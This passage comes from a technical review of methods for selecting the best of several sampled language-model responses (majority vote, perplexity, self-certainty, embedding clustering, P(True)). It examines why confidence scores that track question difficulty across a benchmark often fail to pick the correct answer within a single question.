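| Universal self-consistency | 60.02 | – | 69.71 | 85.18 | 28.20 | 27.60 |
| Embedding clusters | 61.92 | 88.65 | 69.00 | 87.32 | 29.74 | 28.03 |
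| Vote over final answers | 67.32 | 90.22 | – | – | – | – |

On MATH-500, self-certainty raised Llama's accuracy by 2 points, while the rule that Choi and Li labelled self-certainty lowered it by 11. This strengthens the suspicion that the two studies tested different rules. The 2-point gain was still much smaller than the vote's 15 points. With 256 candidates, self-certainty scored 51.65%, slightly worse than a random pick, while the vote improved further to 71.90%.

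Clustering full solutions scored between self-certainty and the vote for both models. It also did worse than the vote with larger models. With 256 candidates from Llama 70B, clustering scored 78.8% and the vote 81.7%, compared with 70.0% for a random pick.

The differences on code are smaller. With Llama, the three methods were within about a point of one another at N = 16, or fewer than two of the 164 problems. With Qwen, clustering had a clearer lead, reaching 88.11% with 256 candidates while self-certainty stayed at 84.73%. Universal self-consistency did worse with large pools for both models.

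No method changed the quality of the summaries much. The largest improvement at any N was 0.8 ROUGE points, for clustering with Llama, and universal self-consistency did worse than random selection with that model. ROUGE also favors agreement methods, because a summary that shares most of its wording with the other candidates is likely to contain the obvious facts in the obvious words, which are also likely to appear in the reference. A higher score does not show that a reader would prefer the summary.

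Ontalvilla and colleagues did not test perplexity, so their study cannot show whether perplexity or self-certainty is better for code. Choi and Li made the only direct comparison of the two on code, and the self-certainty row in their results is in doubt. The evidence supports trying perplexity, self-certainty or similarity between candidates when selecting programs, but it doesn't establish a ranking of the three methods.

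### When matching answers goes wrong

The vote has the strongest record where a program can match final answers reliably, but its advantage can disappear with very few candidates, because ties are common. On MATH-500, the vote was 58.2% accurate with four responses from Llama 3.1 8B. Ontalvilla and colleagues got 60.1% by clustering embeddings of the final answers instead, possibly because embeddings can group answers that differ only in notation. By 16 candidates the vote was ahead, and with 256 it led by 2.7 points.

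Poor matching can do much more harm than this. Nguyen and colleagues give an example from GPQA in which six of ten responses have the right answer, γB, but write it in different ways. Some spell out "gamma", some use LaTeX, and some add text after the answer. If only identical strings count as matches, each of the ten responses gets one vote, and the tie has to be broken arbitrarily. This is surface form competition again, because the answer-extraction program did not remove the differences in wording.

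Nguyen and colleagues' simple remedy is to embed each final answer, average the embeddings, and return the answer closest to the average. This selector scored 65.8% on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 52.8% for the exact-match vote. Some of that 13-point difference would probably disappear if the vote used a better answer extractor, since GSM8K answers are numbers.

The vote can even lose to perplexity in such conditions. On formal logic questions with Llama-3.2-3B, the vote scored 16.1%, compared with 29.9% for choosing the highest average log-probability and 34.9% for greedy decoding. Nguyen and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and kept empty and degenerate outputs, and they say this is why selection sometimes did worse than greedy decoding. If several responses lack an answer and the program counts a blank as an answer, the blank can win the vote.

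Keeping responses without an answer also hurt selection by perplexity badly on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B. Selecting by average log-probability scored 24.9%, while greedy decoding scored 65.0%. In Kang and colleagues' test, which discarded responses without an answer, perplexity improved accuracy on GSM8K by about 5 points. The two tests also used different models and temperatures, but filtering out failed responses probably matters more in practice than choosing between perplexity and self-certainty.

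### The distance to the ceiling

All these rules miss many correct answers that are among the candidates. With ten responses from Llama-3.2-3B, at least one was right on 92.6% of GSM8K questions, and lucky guesses add little to that figure because the answers are numbers. The vote scored 78.0%, only about 4 points above perplexity's 73.9% but about 15 points below what a perfect selector would score.

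Averaged over the five benchmarks that Nguyen and colleagues report for this model, the vote scored 53.6% and perplexity 53.1%, with a ceiling of 79.2%. Their best selector reached 60.2%. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions account for some of the gap between that and the ceiling.

In Choi and Li's test on MATH-500, a trained reward model picked a correct response from 16 Llama candidates for 63% of problems, compared with 49% for ModeX and 48% for perplexity. So for at least one problem in eight, the candidates included a correct response that the reward model picked and ModeX did not.

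Drawing more samples does not close the gap. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports results for a Qwen model on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. Raising N from 16 to 32 lifted the ceiling from 86.0% to 87.9%, but the vote only from 76.8% to 77.1%. A probe that uses the model's internal activations to score responses stayed at 77.8%. The extra samples included correct answers to more questions, but those answers were mostly too rare to win a vote.

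## Knowing which questions are easy is not knowing which answer is right

Token-level confidence can track accuracy well across a benchmark, yet selectors that rely on it miss many correct candidates. This can happen because a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, while a selector compares candidates for a single question. A score can be higher on easy questions than on hard ones without being higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question.

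### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if about 70% of the responses with confidence 0.7 are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of how far a score falls short of this is the expected calibration error. It sorts the responses into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins. With 15 bins of equal width, as in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), the error for $M$ responses is

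$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{15} \frac{|B_b|}{M}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|,$$

where $|B_b|$ is the number of responses in bin $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ their average confidence and $\bar{y}_b$ the share of them that are right. Self-certainty has no calibration error as it stands, because a score of 17 is not a probability. One would first have to fit a curve that turns scores into probabilities, using questions with known answers.

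A well-calibrated score can still be uninformative. If a model gets 60% of a benchmark right, a confidence of 0.6 for every response is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which responses are right. Resolution measures how much actual accuracy differs between levels of confidence, so it is zero for the constant 0.6. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three confidence signals with calibration errors between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart, but agreement among samples had more than twice the resolution of the confidence the model stated in words. The comparison is a little loose because each signal covered a different set of questions.

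AUROC, which Badshah and colleagues applied to vote margins, is the probability that a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters, so AUROC applies directly to perplexity and self-certainty. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) favors AUROC over calibration because neither a model's stated confidence nor the agreement among a few samples has a reliable numerical scale.

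A badly calibrated score can still rank responses fairly well. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026), language models stated an average confidence of 79% in 23,391 candidate answers, of which 52% were right, but their confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72. Recalibrating the scores with a curve that never decreases can correct the overconfidence but does little for the ranking, because such a curve cannot reverse the order of two scores, though it can make them equal.

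### What pooling hides

Researchers usually compute both measures on responses pooled from a whole benchmark. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example of what pooling can hide. A model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each. It gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. Every response to the easy question scores 1, and every response to the hard question scores 0. The pool then has ten correct and ten incorrect responses, which form 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response.

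| Correct response to | Incorrect response to | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | Correct response |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | Tie |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | Tie |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | Incorrect response |

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.9, because each of the 18 ties counts as half. Within each question every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5 and a selector that uses this score picks at random. Checking calibration would not expose the problem, because scores of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0 would be perfectly calibrated and the selector would still pick at random.

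Selection depends only on the order of the scores among candidates for the same question. Adding 5 to all of them would not change which one is highest. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, therefore splits the score of candidate $i$ for question $q$ into the question's average and the candidate's deviation from it:

$$S_{qi} = \bar{S}_q + \varepsilon_{qi}.$$

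A selector uses only the deviations $\varepsilon_{qi}$, but a pooled measure also rewards a score whose averages $\bar{S}_q$ are high for easy questions.

Zhou and colleagues measure the two abilities separately. Within-question discrimination is the AUROC among responses to one question, averaged over all questions that have both right and wrong responses. For cross-question discrimination they use a C-index. It takes two questions that the model gets right at different rates, $r_q > r_{q'}$, and gives the probability that the easier one also has the higher average score:

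$$C = \Pr(\bar{S}_q > \bar{S}_{q'} \mid r_q > r_{q'}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(\bar{S}_q = \bar{S}_{q'} \mid r_q > r_{q'}).$$

In the example with two questions, $C$ is 1. That would help someone decide which question needs more samples, but not which sample to return.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled AUROC as a weighted average,

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda A_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)A_{\text{between}},$$

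where $\lambda$ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both responses answer the same question. It is 0.18 in the example, but it shrinks as a benchmark gets more questions. If an experiment has only one response per question, $\lambda$ is zero and the pooled AUROC contains no information about selection at all.

Bulut also describes a score that does very well on the pooled measure and as badly as possible within questions. It gives each attempt the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. On 128 MATH problems with 256 attempts each from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, its pooled AUROC was 0.981. Within a problem, however, every wrong attempt scores higher than every right one. If 100 of the 256 attempts are right, for example, a correct attempt has 99 correct ones among the other 255, while an incorrect attempt has 100. The AUROC within a problem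 is therefore 0, and a selector using this score would return a wrong candidate whenever there was one.

That score ignores the text of the attempt, but one computed from the attempt itself can have a similar weakness. Bulut rebuilt a published probe that predicts whether an attempt will succeed from the model's internal activations after only four tokens. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when attempts at different problems were pooled. Within a problem, it was 0.496, no better than chance, on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare.

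Landesberg found a milder version of the same gap in a language model acting as a judge. GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 chat prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the top-rated response gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have given. This was partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings, so two-thirds of the pairs tied. Token-level scores have an advantage here because averages over hundreds of tokens almost never tie.

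### The best-calibrated score was the least useful

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, tested whether good calibration makes a confidence score useful for choosing between answers. They used nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 2 to 123 billion parameters. Each model gave 30 responses per question on GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks). They compared four scores:

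- **Verbal binary.** After answering, the model rates its confidence as 0 or 1.
- **Verbal 0–100.** The model rates its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.
- **Response probability.** This is 1 divided by perplexity, so it ranks candidates exactly as a perplexity selector does.
- **P(True).** The model gets the same prompt as for the binary rating, and the score is the probability it gives to the token "1".

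In the table, a lower calibration error means a better score. The last column gives the share of samples that a confidence-weighted vote of ten responses saves compared with an ordinary vote of equal accuracy.

| Score | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal binary | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Verbal 0–100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Response probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
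| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The binary rating was by far the best calibrated of the four scores but saved the fewest samples. Response probability was the worst calibrated but came second in both within-question discrimination and samples saved. Ranking the scores by within-question discrimination gives the same order as ranking them by samples saved, but ranking them by calibration error does not. These results suggest that calibration is a poor guide to usefulness, though they cover only four scores. They don't suggest that calibration does harm, since P(True) was both the most useful score and the second best calibrated.

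The calibration errors were measured after temperature scaling, which adjusts a score with one fitted parameter, so the raw scores may have been further off. For the discrimination figures, Taubenfeld and colleagues probably counted ties as half. Their printed formula gives ties no credit, which would make 52.2% surprisingly high for a rating of 0 or 1, since such ratings must tie very often.

For a choice between two candidates, these percentages translate directly into accuracy. The selector matters only when one candidate is right and the other wrong. A random pick then succeeds half the time, a perfect selector always succeeds, and a score with within-question discrimination $A$ succeeds with probability $A$. It therefore achieves

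$$\frac{A - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2A - 1$$

of the possible improvement over random choice, which is 18% for response probability and 25% for P(True). This calculation needs an average that counts every pair equally, as Taubenfeld and colleagues' does, so that evenly split questions weigh more than lopsided ones.

With more than two candidates, the result depends on which one scores highest. Suppose five candidates are right and five are wrong, and one wrong candidate scores highest, followed by all five right ones. The right candidate scores higher in 20 of the 25 right-wrong pairs, so the discrimination is 0.8, but the selector returns a wrong answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that returning the response with the highest P(True) out of ten was 4.5% less accurate, in relative terms, than an ordinary vote.

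The within-question discrimination of P(True) varied widely between models and tasks, from 53.5% for Qwen2.5-72B on BIG-Bench Hard to 81.4% for the 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K. Larger models did not reliably do better. The 123-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 66.1% on GSM8K, and Qwen2.5-3B scored 56.3% on BIG-Bench Hard, higher than Qwen2.5-72B. When Gemma 2 9B answered MATH problems, the response with the higher P(True) was more likely to be right if the difference between the two scores was larger.

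Perplexity and self-certainty are by-products of generating the response, but P(True) requires the model to evaluate its own response afterwards. This takes little extra compute, since the model only has to process a further prompt of about 20 tokens and predict one more token.

### Token-level scores on contest and science questions

Zhou and colleagues tested only token-level scores, on harder questions and with newer models that reason at length. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 problems a year. Five models each gave 512 responses per question, for a total of 660,480. The comparison included the roughly 97% that had a usable answer.

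The four scores are computed from the 20 most probable tokens at each position and averaged over the whole response. One is the top-20 version of self-certainty. Negative entropy is entropy with its sign reversed, so that higher means more confident. Maximum log-probability is the logarithm of the top token's probability. The logit gap is the top token's logit minus that of the twentieth most probable token. The table shows averages over models and datasets, and its last column leaves out questions that a model always or never got right.

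| Score | Within-question | Cross-question | Cross-question, mixed outcomes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 | 0.666 |
| Self-certainty (top 20) | 0.615 | 0.733 | 0.661 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 | 0.608 |
| Maximum log-probability | 0.528 | 0.659 | 0.606 |

Over the full set of questions, cross-question discrimination was higher than within-question discrimination for all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score, but the difference was statistically clear for only 34. There were also large differences between models that are not visible in the averages.

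| Model | Self-certainty, within | Self-certainty, cross | Negative entropy, within | Negative entropy, cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.672 | 0.752 | 0.499 | 0.647 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.644 | 0.750 | 0.502 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.655 | 0.775 | 0.666 | 0.774 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.573 | 0.728 | 0.482 | 0.623 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.662 | 0.510 | 0.632 |

For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, every score was close to chance within questions, between 0.508 and 0.529. For Gemma 4-E4B, all four scores did about equally well. For the two Qwen models, self-certainty carried some information about which response was right, but negative entropy carried none. Both scores use the same 20 probabilities, but the small ones barely affect entropy, so the useful information for these models must lie mostly in how improbable the unlikely tokens were.

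Zhou and colleagues did not test perplexity, but it is closely related to entropy, so it would probably also be near chance for four of the five models. The link is looser here because they sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. Taubenfeld and colleagues' 59.0% came from older models that wrote shorter solutions to mostly easier questions, and neither study shows which of these differences matters.

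Self-certainty distinguished correct from incorrect responses better on the AIME problems (0.62 and 0.64) than on GPQA-Diamond (0.58). Lucky guesses on GPQA-Diamond's multiple-choice questions may be part of the reason, since no score based on the reasoning should favour them. Scoring only the end of a response worked slightly better on average than scoring all of it.

Mallappa found values in the same range with a much smaller model. The average top-20 score had a within-question AUROC of 0.595 on GSM8K. A variant from Fu and colleagues, which takes the lowest average over any stretch of 2,048 tokens, reached 0.625 on GSM8K and 0.585 on MATH-500. Preferring the shortest solution did at least as well, with 0.636 on GSM8K and 0.715 on MATH-500. The MATH-500 figures are uncertain because only 31 of the 200 problems had both right and wrong answers.

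### Is the gap as large as it looks?

The C-index and the within-question AUROC are not directly comparable, because the C-index compares averages over about 500 responses, in which much of the noise cancels out, while the AUROC compares single responses. Zhou and colleagues therefore also took all pairs of a correct and an incorrect response and separated same-question pairs from different-question pairs. The correct response scored higher on the logit gap in 58.3% of same-question pairs and 80.1% of different-question pairs. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, almost identical to the second figure, because 99% of the pairs come from different questions. On its own, the pooled AUROC would therefore make the logit gap look better at choosing among responses to the same question than it is.

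Self-certainty had nearly the same values, 0.584 within the same question and 0.797 pooled across questions. By the formula for two candidates, 0.584 corresponds to 17% of the possible improvement over random choice. Negative entropy had a same-question value of 0.509, which corresponds to 2%.

These same-question figures are lower than the 0.615 in the table because they give equal weight to every pair rather than to every question. An evenly split question with 512 responses has 65,536 correct–incorrect pairs, while one with a single correct response has 511, so evenly split questions dominate the count. For Gemma 4-26B, the change in weighting lowers the logit gap's figure from 0.568 to 0.498, so the score seems to have been useless for that model on those questions.

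The choice of questions explains part of the gap between cross-question and within-question discrimination. Questions that a model always or never gets right are the easiest to tell apart, so they raise cross-question discrimination. They don't affect within-question discrimination, because they have no pairs of correct and incorrect answers to compare. When Zhou and colleagues left them out, 865 of the 1,290 model–question combinations remained. For self-certainty, the advantage of cross-question over within-question discrimination fell from 0.119 to 0.046, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.105. The interval for the logit gap also includes zero, while those for negative entropy and maximum log-probability do not. For Gemma 4-26B, self-certainty discriminated better within questions (0.573) than across them (0.491), though the interval is wide.

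Self-certainty may not be better at ranking questions than at ranking answers once the extreme questions are removed. Removing them does not make it a better selector, because its within-question discrimination is 0.615 either way.

### How many top tokens to count

Zhou and colleagues also measured the gap between the top token and a lower-ranked token, varying the rank of the second token. They used a separate set of responses that included the 100 largest logits at each position. The table gives the within-question AUROC.

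| Rank of the other token | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4-E4B | Gemma 4-26B | GPT-OSS-20B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 0.635 | 0.642 | 0.699 | 0.590 | 0.506 | 0.614 |
| 11th | 0.661 | 0.669 | 0.698 | 0.595 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| 20th | 0.662 | 0.672 | 0.699 | 0.594 | 0.499 | 0.625 |
| 100th | 0.668 | 0.677 | 0.697 | 0.594 | 0.496 | 0.626 |

Going from the third token to the eleventh helped the Qwen models a little, and going further made almost no difference to the average. Cross-question discrimination followed the same pattern, rising from 0.738 to 0.757 and then to 0.764. A service that returns 20 log-probabilities per position is therefore nearly as useful here as one that returns 100.

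The result does not apply to full self-certainty, which depends mainly on tokens far below the top 100. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) found little difference between entropy computed from the top 20 tokens and from the whole vocabulary, but they did not make this comparison for self-certainty.

### Good estimates from noisy scores

Cross-question information is well suited to estimating how accurate a model is on a new kind of question without knowing the answers, which is how Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used it. For each of nine models, they trained a small classifier on statistics of the entropy in the model's responses to GSM8K and OlympiadBench, then averaged the classifier's predictions over each of eight other science and mathematics benchmarks. The correlation between estimated and actual accuracy was at least 0.90 for eight of the nine models.

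The quality of these estimates was almost unrelated to how well the classifier separated right responses from wrong ones. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro explain that errors in the individual predictions cancel out in the average. This doesn't help a selector, because it has only one score per candidate and picks the candidate with the highest.

Their pooled results for perplexity also varied sharply between benchmarks. For GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC for predicting correctness from low perplexity was 0.76 on OlympiadBench but 0.41 on MATH and 0.33 on GSM8K, where correct responses tended to have higher perplexity than incorrect ones. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the AUROC was about 0.7 on all three. They limited responses to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off some longer reasoning.

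Scores that assess the content of an answer can do better within questions. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a trained scorer that takes the question and the response as input. Its AUROC was 0.863 overall and 0.726 within questions. It still reached 0.805 overall without the question, so it relied mainly on the response. But the responses to each question came from several models, and telling a strong model's answer from a weak one's may be easier than choosing among samples from one model.

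In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the confidence that models stated in words had an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models, even among attempts at questions with the same estimated difficulty. Taubenfeld and colleagues found a much lower 56% for ratings from 0 to 100. The two studies used different models and tasks, and their comparisons also differ, because questions with the same estimated difficulty can still differ in ways that affect both confidence and accuracy.

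## What token-level confidence responds to

Token-level confidence only weakly separates correct candidates from incorrect ones, and for some models it does not separate them at all. The scores may mostly reflect surface features of the text, such as fluency, formatting and the amount of copying, or they may reflect the reasoning, but only faintly. Researchers have tried to test these two explanations by disrupting the reasoning while keeping the sentences intact, and by comparing the scores of different kinds of tokens.

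### Breaking the links between steps

In the most direct test, Kim and Kim drew ten responses per question from each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. The questions came from MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and two sets of multiple-choice logic questions, LogiQA and AR-LSAT. An evaluator language model then scored each finished response by its average log-probability, entropy and self-certainty.

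The candidates and their final answers stayed the same throughout. Only the evaluator's view of them changed, in five ways:

- **Masking.** The evaluator scored each step without access to the steps before it. A stricter version also hid the question.
- **Small evaluator.** A model with 0.5 billion parameters computed the scores.
- **Shuffling.** The sentences of each response appeared in random order.
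- **Paraphrasing.** A language model rewrote every sentence and kept its meaning.
- **Truncation.** The evaluator read only the beginning of each response.

Kim and Kim report that these changes barely affected accuracy, though most of them should have ruined selection if the scores depended on whether each step follows from the earlier ones. They conclude that the scores mainly measure local fluency and familiar answer formats.

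The table gives the accuracy of selection by self-certainty in per cent, averaged over the three models.

| Benchmark | Intact | Shuffled | Small evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.47 | 62.27 | 62.40 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 38.38 | 38.05 | 37.71 |
| GSM8K | 90.27 | 87.92 | 88.25 |
| LogiQA | 52.64 | 52.23 | 51.31 |
| AR-LSAT | 46.09 | 45.80 | 41.45 |

Shuffling and the small evaluator both lowered scores on all five benchmarks, but the losses were small, averaging 1.3 points for shuffling and 2.3 for the small evaluator. Whether they are marginal depends on how much selection had gained. On MATH-500, shuffling lowered the score by 3.2 points. Self-certainty gained 2 to 2.5 points over a random pick in Ontalvilla and colleagues' test, so shuffling may have removed much of the benefit of selection.

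Results for single models changed more than these averages. Selecting Qwen's answers to GPQA-Diamond by self-certainty gave 52.0% accuracy with intact responses and 44.4% with shuffled ones. Accuracy was 45.5% and 42.9% under the two kinds of masking, and 45% with the small evaluator. For Llama on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 46.2% to 41.4% with shuffling and to 38.0% with the small evaluator. Phi's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose with shuffling, from 21.7%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing, to 27.8%, a gain of 12 questions out of 198.

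The single-model figures may be unreliable because they do not fit the averages in the table. They put Qwen at 36% on GSM8K, although it gets 96% on the much harder MATH-500. A fault in checking the GSM8K answers probably caused the low score, and the averaged table, which shows 90% on GSM8K, probably comes from corrected runs.

Shuffling changed Llama's accuracy in opposite directions depending on the score used to select answers. Accuracy fell from 32.0% to 30.1% with self-certainty and rose from 24.5% to 26.5% with log-probability. These changes cancel in the average over all three scores, which Kim and Kim describe as virtually unchanged, at 29.05% before shuffling and 29.01% after. The rise is hard to read as a sign that log-probability tracks anything useful. On MATH-500, log-probability picked a right answer from Llama's candidates only 21.0% of the time with intact responses, compared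 with 46.2% for self-certainty, and shuffling raised log-probability's rate to 29.2%.

Some of the combinations could not have shown a drop. Accuracy on MATH-500 with Qwen's responses is between 93% and 96% whichever score is used to choose among them, shuffled or not, so nearly all the candidates must be right and almost any choice succeeds. In the single-model results for AR-LSAT, choosing by self-certainty gave between 16% and 23% accuracy on questions with five options, which is about what guessing gives, so there was no information for a disruption to remove.

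Kim and Kim tested paraphrasing and truncation only on Qwen's responses to MATH-500, where too few candidates were wrong for accuracy to fall much. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of two scores by 0.2 points, or one question, and left the third unchanged. The test could have been informative on a benchmark with more wrong candidates, though the result might not have supported the fluency explanation. Rewriting every candidate in the same formal style should remove much of their difference in fluency, so a score that measured only fluency should then select no better than chance.

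The conclusion also goes further than the experiments, which support the narrower claim that selection by these scores depends only modestly on how the steps connect. Masking and shuffling destroy the relations between steps but preserve what is right or wrong within each step. An evaluator can assign a low probability to "17 × 6 = 112" without the line before it. A score that detects such errors would still work fairly well after masking, and it would be responding to correctness rather than style.

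### A score meant to isolate the reasoning

Kim and Kim went on to propose a score that should depend more on the links between steps. Let $R(y)$ be the ordinary confidence of response $y$ and $\widehat{R}(y)$ its confidence under masking. The contrastive score is

$$R_{\text{causal}}(y) = R(y) - \alpha\,\widehat{R}(y),$$

where $\alpha$ is a weight that they set to 0.5. A fluent sentence scores well with or without its context, so subtracting the masked score should cancel part of its fluency. What remains should be larger for a response whose steps become more predictable given the earlier ones.

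The results do not show an improvement, though the idea is reasonable. In their text, Kim and Kim report a small lead for the contrastive score over self-certainty, 39.11% to 38.72%, but those averages include the doubtful GSM8K results. In the table with plausible GSM8K figures, self-certainty is ahead on all five benchmarks when the responses are intact, averaging 58.6% against 57.9%. Across all conditions, it leads in 11 of 15 rows.

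In the same table, the contrastive score is slightly less sensitive to disrupted reasoning than self-certainty is, although it was also meant to be more sensitive. Shuffling lowers its average accuracy by 1.0 points, compared with 1.3 for self-certainty, and using the small evaluator lowers it by 1.8, compared with 2.3.

Varying $\alpha$ improved accuracy little or not at all. Qwen did best at $\alpha = 0$, which is plain self-certainty. Llama's accuracy stayed within half a point for every value tried, and Phi's rose by about one point at most. A high contrastive score may not indicate good reasoning. A response that repeats itself could gain from the subtraction, because masking hides the text it copies.

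### Where in a response the information lies

Kim and Kim's truncation test seems to be weak evidence that a short opening is enough to rank candidates. Accuracy stayed stable when they kept between 1,000 and 30,000 tokens of each response, and was already competitive at 5,000 to 10,000. But they reported an average response length of about 22,000 characters, probably 5,000 to 8,000 tokens of mathematical text. If the cut-offs really are in tokens, a limit of 10,000 would not shorten the typical response. Even a useless score would have looked competitive at 1,000 tokens, because nearly all of Qwen's candidates were right.

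Zhou and colleagues ran a better test of the same question, using contest and science problems with many more wrong candidates. They averaged the logit gap, which is the top token's logit minus the twentieth-ranked token's, over different parts of each response.

| Part scored | Within-question discrimination | Cross-question discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 tokens | 0.500 | 0.723 |
| Last 1,000 tokens | 0.626 | 0.731 |
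| Whole response | 0.615 | 0.740 |

Confidence over the first 1,000 tokens of a response predicts the difficulty of the question nearly as well as confidence over the whole response, but it does not predict whether that response will be correct. This held for each of the five models, with within-question values between 0.489 and 0.514. This suggests that the score changes as a solution goes well or badly. If it measured only a general fluency that some responses have and others lack, the first 1,000 tokens should already partly distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones.

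Within-question discrimination over the last 1,000 tokens was still 0.628 after the answer was removed, so the late signal does not come only from the final answer. The signal also grows within the summary, the text that a reasoning model writes for the user after it finishes reasoning, from 0.537 in the first quarter to 0.621 in the last. As Zhou and colleagues note, the content of a summary changes from start to finish, so this increase does not separate the effect of position from that of content. Gemma 4-26B was an exception to the whole pattern, with lower discrimination over the last 1,000 tokens (0.533) than over the full response (0.568).

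The tokens of the final answer are informative on their own. Scoring only these gave an average of 0.633, and for four of the five models it worked better than scoring only the reasoning or only the summary. This makes sense if a model's confidence in its answer depends on the working before it. A model is nearly certain of "24" after a derivation that clearly leads to 24, and less certain after a muddled one. But a wrong derivation can lead just as clearly to a wrong number, which may be why the average is no higher.

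*PiCSAR* (2026) describes a selector built on this distinction. It uses the joint log-likelihood of the reasoning $r$ and the final answer $a$, which splits into two parts:

$$\log P(r, a \mid x) = \log P(r \mid x) + \log P(a \mid r, x).$$

The first part measures confidence in the reasoning, and the second measures confidence in the answer given that reasoning. Correct responses scored higher on both, and selection improved by up to 11.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.8 on AIME 2025. With 30 problems a year, those are gains of three or four problems, but they are still large for a method that uses only the model's own probabilities. They suggest that these probabilities reflect more than fluency. An average log-probability gives the few tokens of an answer almost no weight, so it can lose information that a separate answer term keeps.

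### Digits, symbols and pieces of words

Surface features affect the scores. Zhou and colleagues sorted the 6.6 billion tokens in their responses by the characters each token contains. Word-like tokens made up about 42%, punctuation and formatting 23%, mathematical symbols and variables 20%, and tokens with digits 15%. The table gives the average scores over all models and datasets, and higher values mean more confidence in every column.

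| Kind of token | Self-certainty (top 20) | Negative entropy | Maximum log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 11.69 | −0.535 | −0.264 |
| Punctuation and formatting | 15.31 | −0.238 | −0.112 |
| Symbols and variables | 16.37 | −0.163 | −0.078 |
| Digits | 19.47 | −0.047 | −0.022 |

Words scored lowest on every measure in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. A maximum log-probability of −0.264 means the top token has a probability of about 0.77, while −0.022 means 0.98. Digits probably score so high because most repeat a number from an earlier line or finish a calculation the line has already set up. A word usually has several acceptable alternatives.

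These differences are large enough to change a ranking. If one candidate has 10% more digits than another and 10% fewer words, and is otherwise the same, its top-20 self-certainty is 0.78 higher. In the earlier example of a 200-token solution, one wrong digit lowered the average log-probability by 0.010. Going by the averages in the table, replacing eight word tokens with digits would raise it by about the same amount. A candidate that writes out its arithmetic line by line can therefore score higher than one that explains the same steps in words, whether or not its arithmetic is right.

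How a tokenizer splits words has a similar effect. In two-token words, top-20 self-certainty averaged 12.19 for the first token and 18.16 for the second. In three-token words, it rose from 11.38 to 17.25 and then to 18.75. The first token largely determines the word, and the rest only complete its spelling. A long technical term therefore adds one uncertain token and several nearly certain ones, which can leave average confidence higher than a short common word would.

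It would be natural to drop such tokens from the average. Zhou and colleagues tried this, with little success. They tested two filters on all four scores and measured the change in within-question discrimination:

- **Keeping only the first piece** of each word or number that spans several tokens raised it by 0.001 to 0.003 on average. It helped in only 6 to 8 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset.
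- **Dropping digits and unclassified tokens** raised it by 0.005 to 0.008, and helped in 8 or 9 of the 15.

Words of two to four tokens account for only about 6% of all tokens, so the first filter could have only a limited effect. The second filter clearly helped only on AIME 2024, where it raised the discrimination of the logit gap by 0.025. It made almost no difference on AIME 2025 or GPQA-Diamond.

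Giving the four kinds of token equal weight worked somewhat better than dropping any of them. For the logit gap, equal weighting raised within-question discrimination by an average of about 0.01 across the five models, with gains in four of them. It raised cross-question discrimination by about 0.02.

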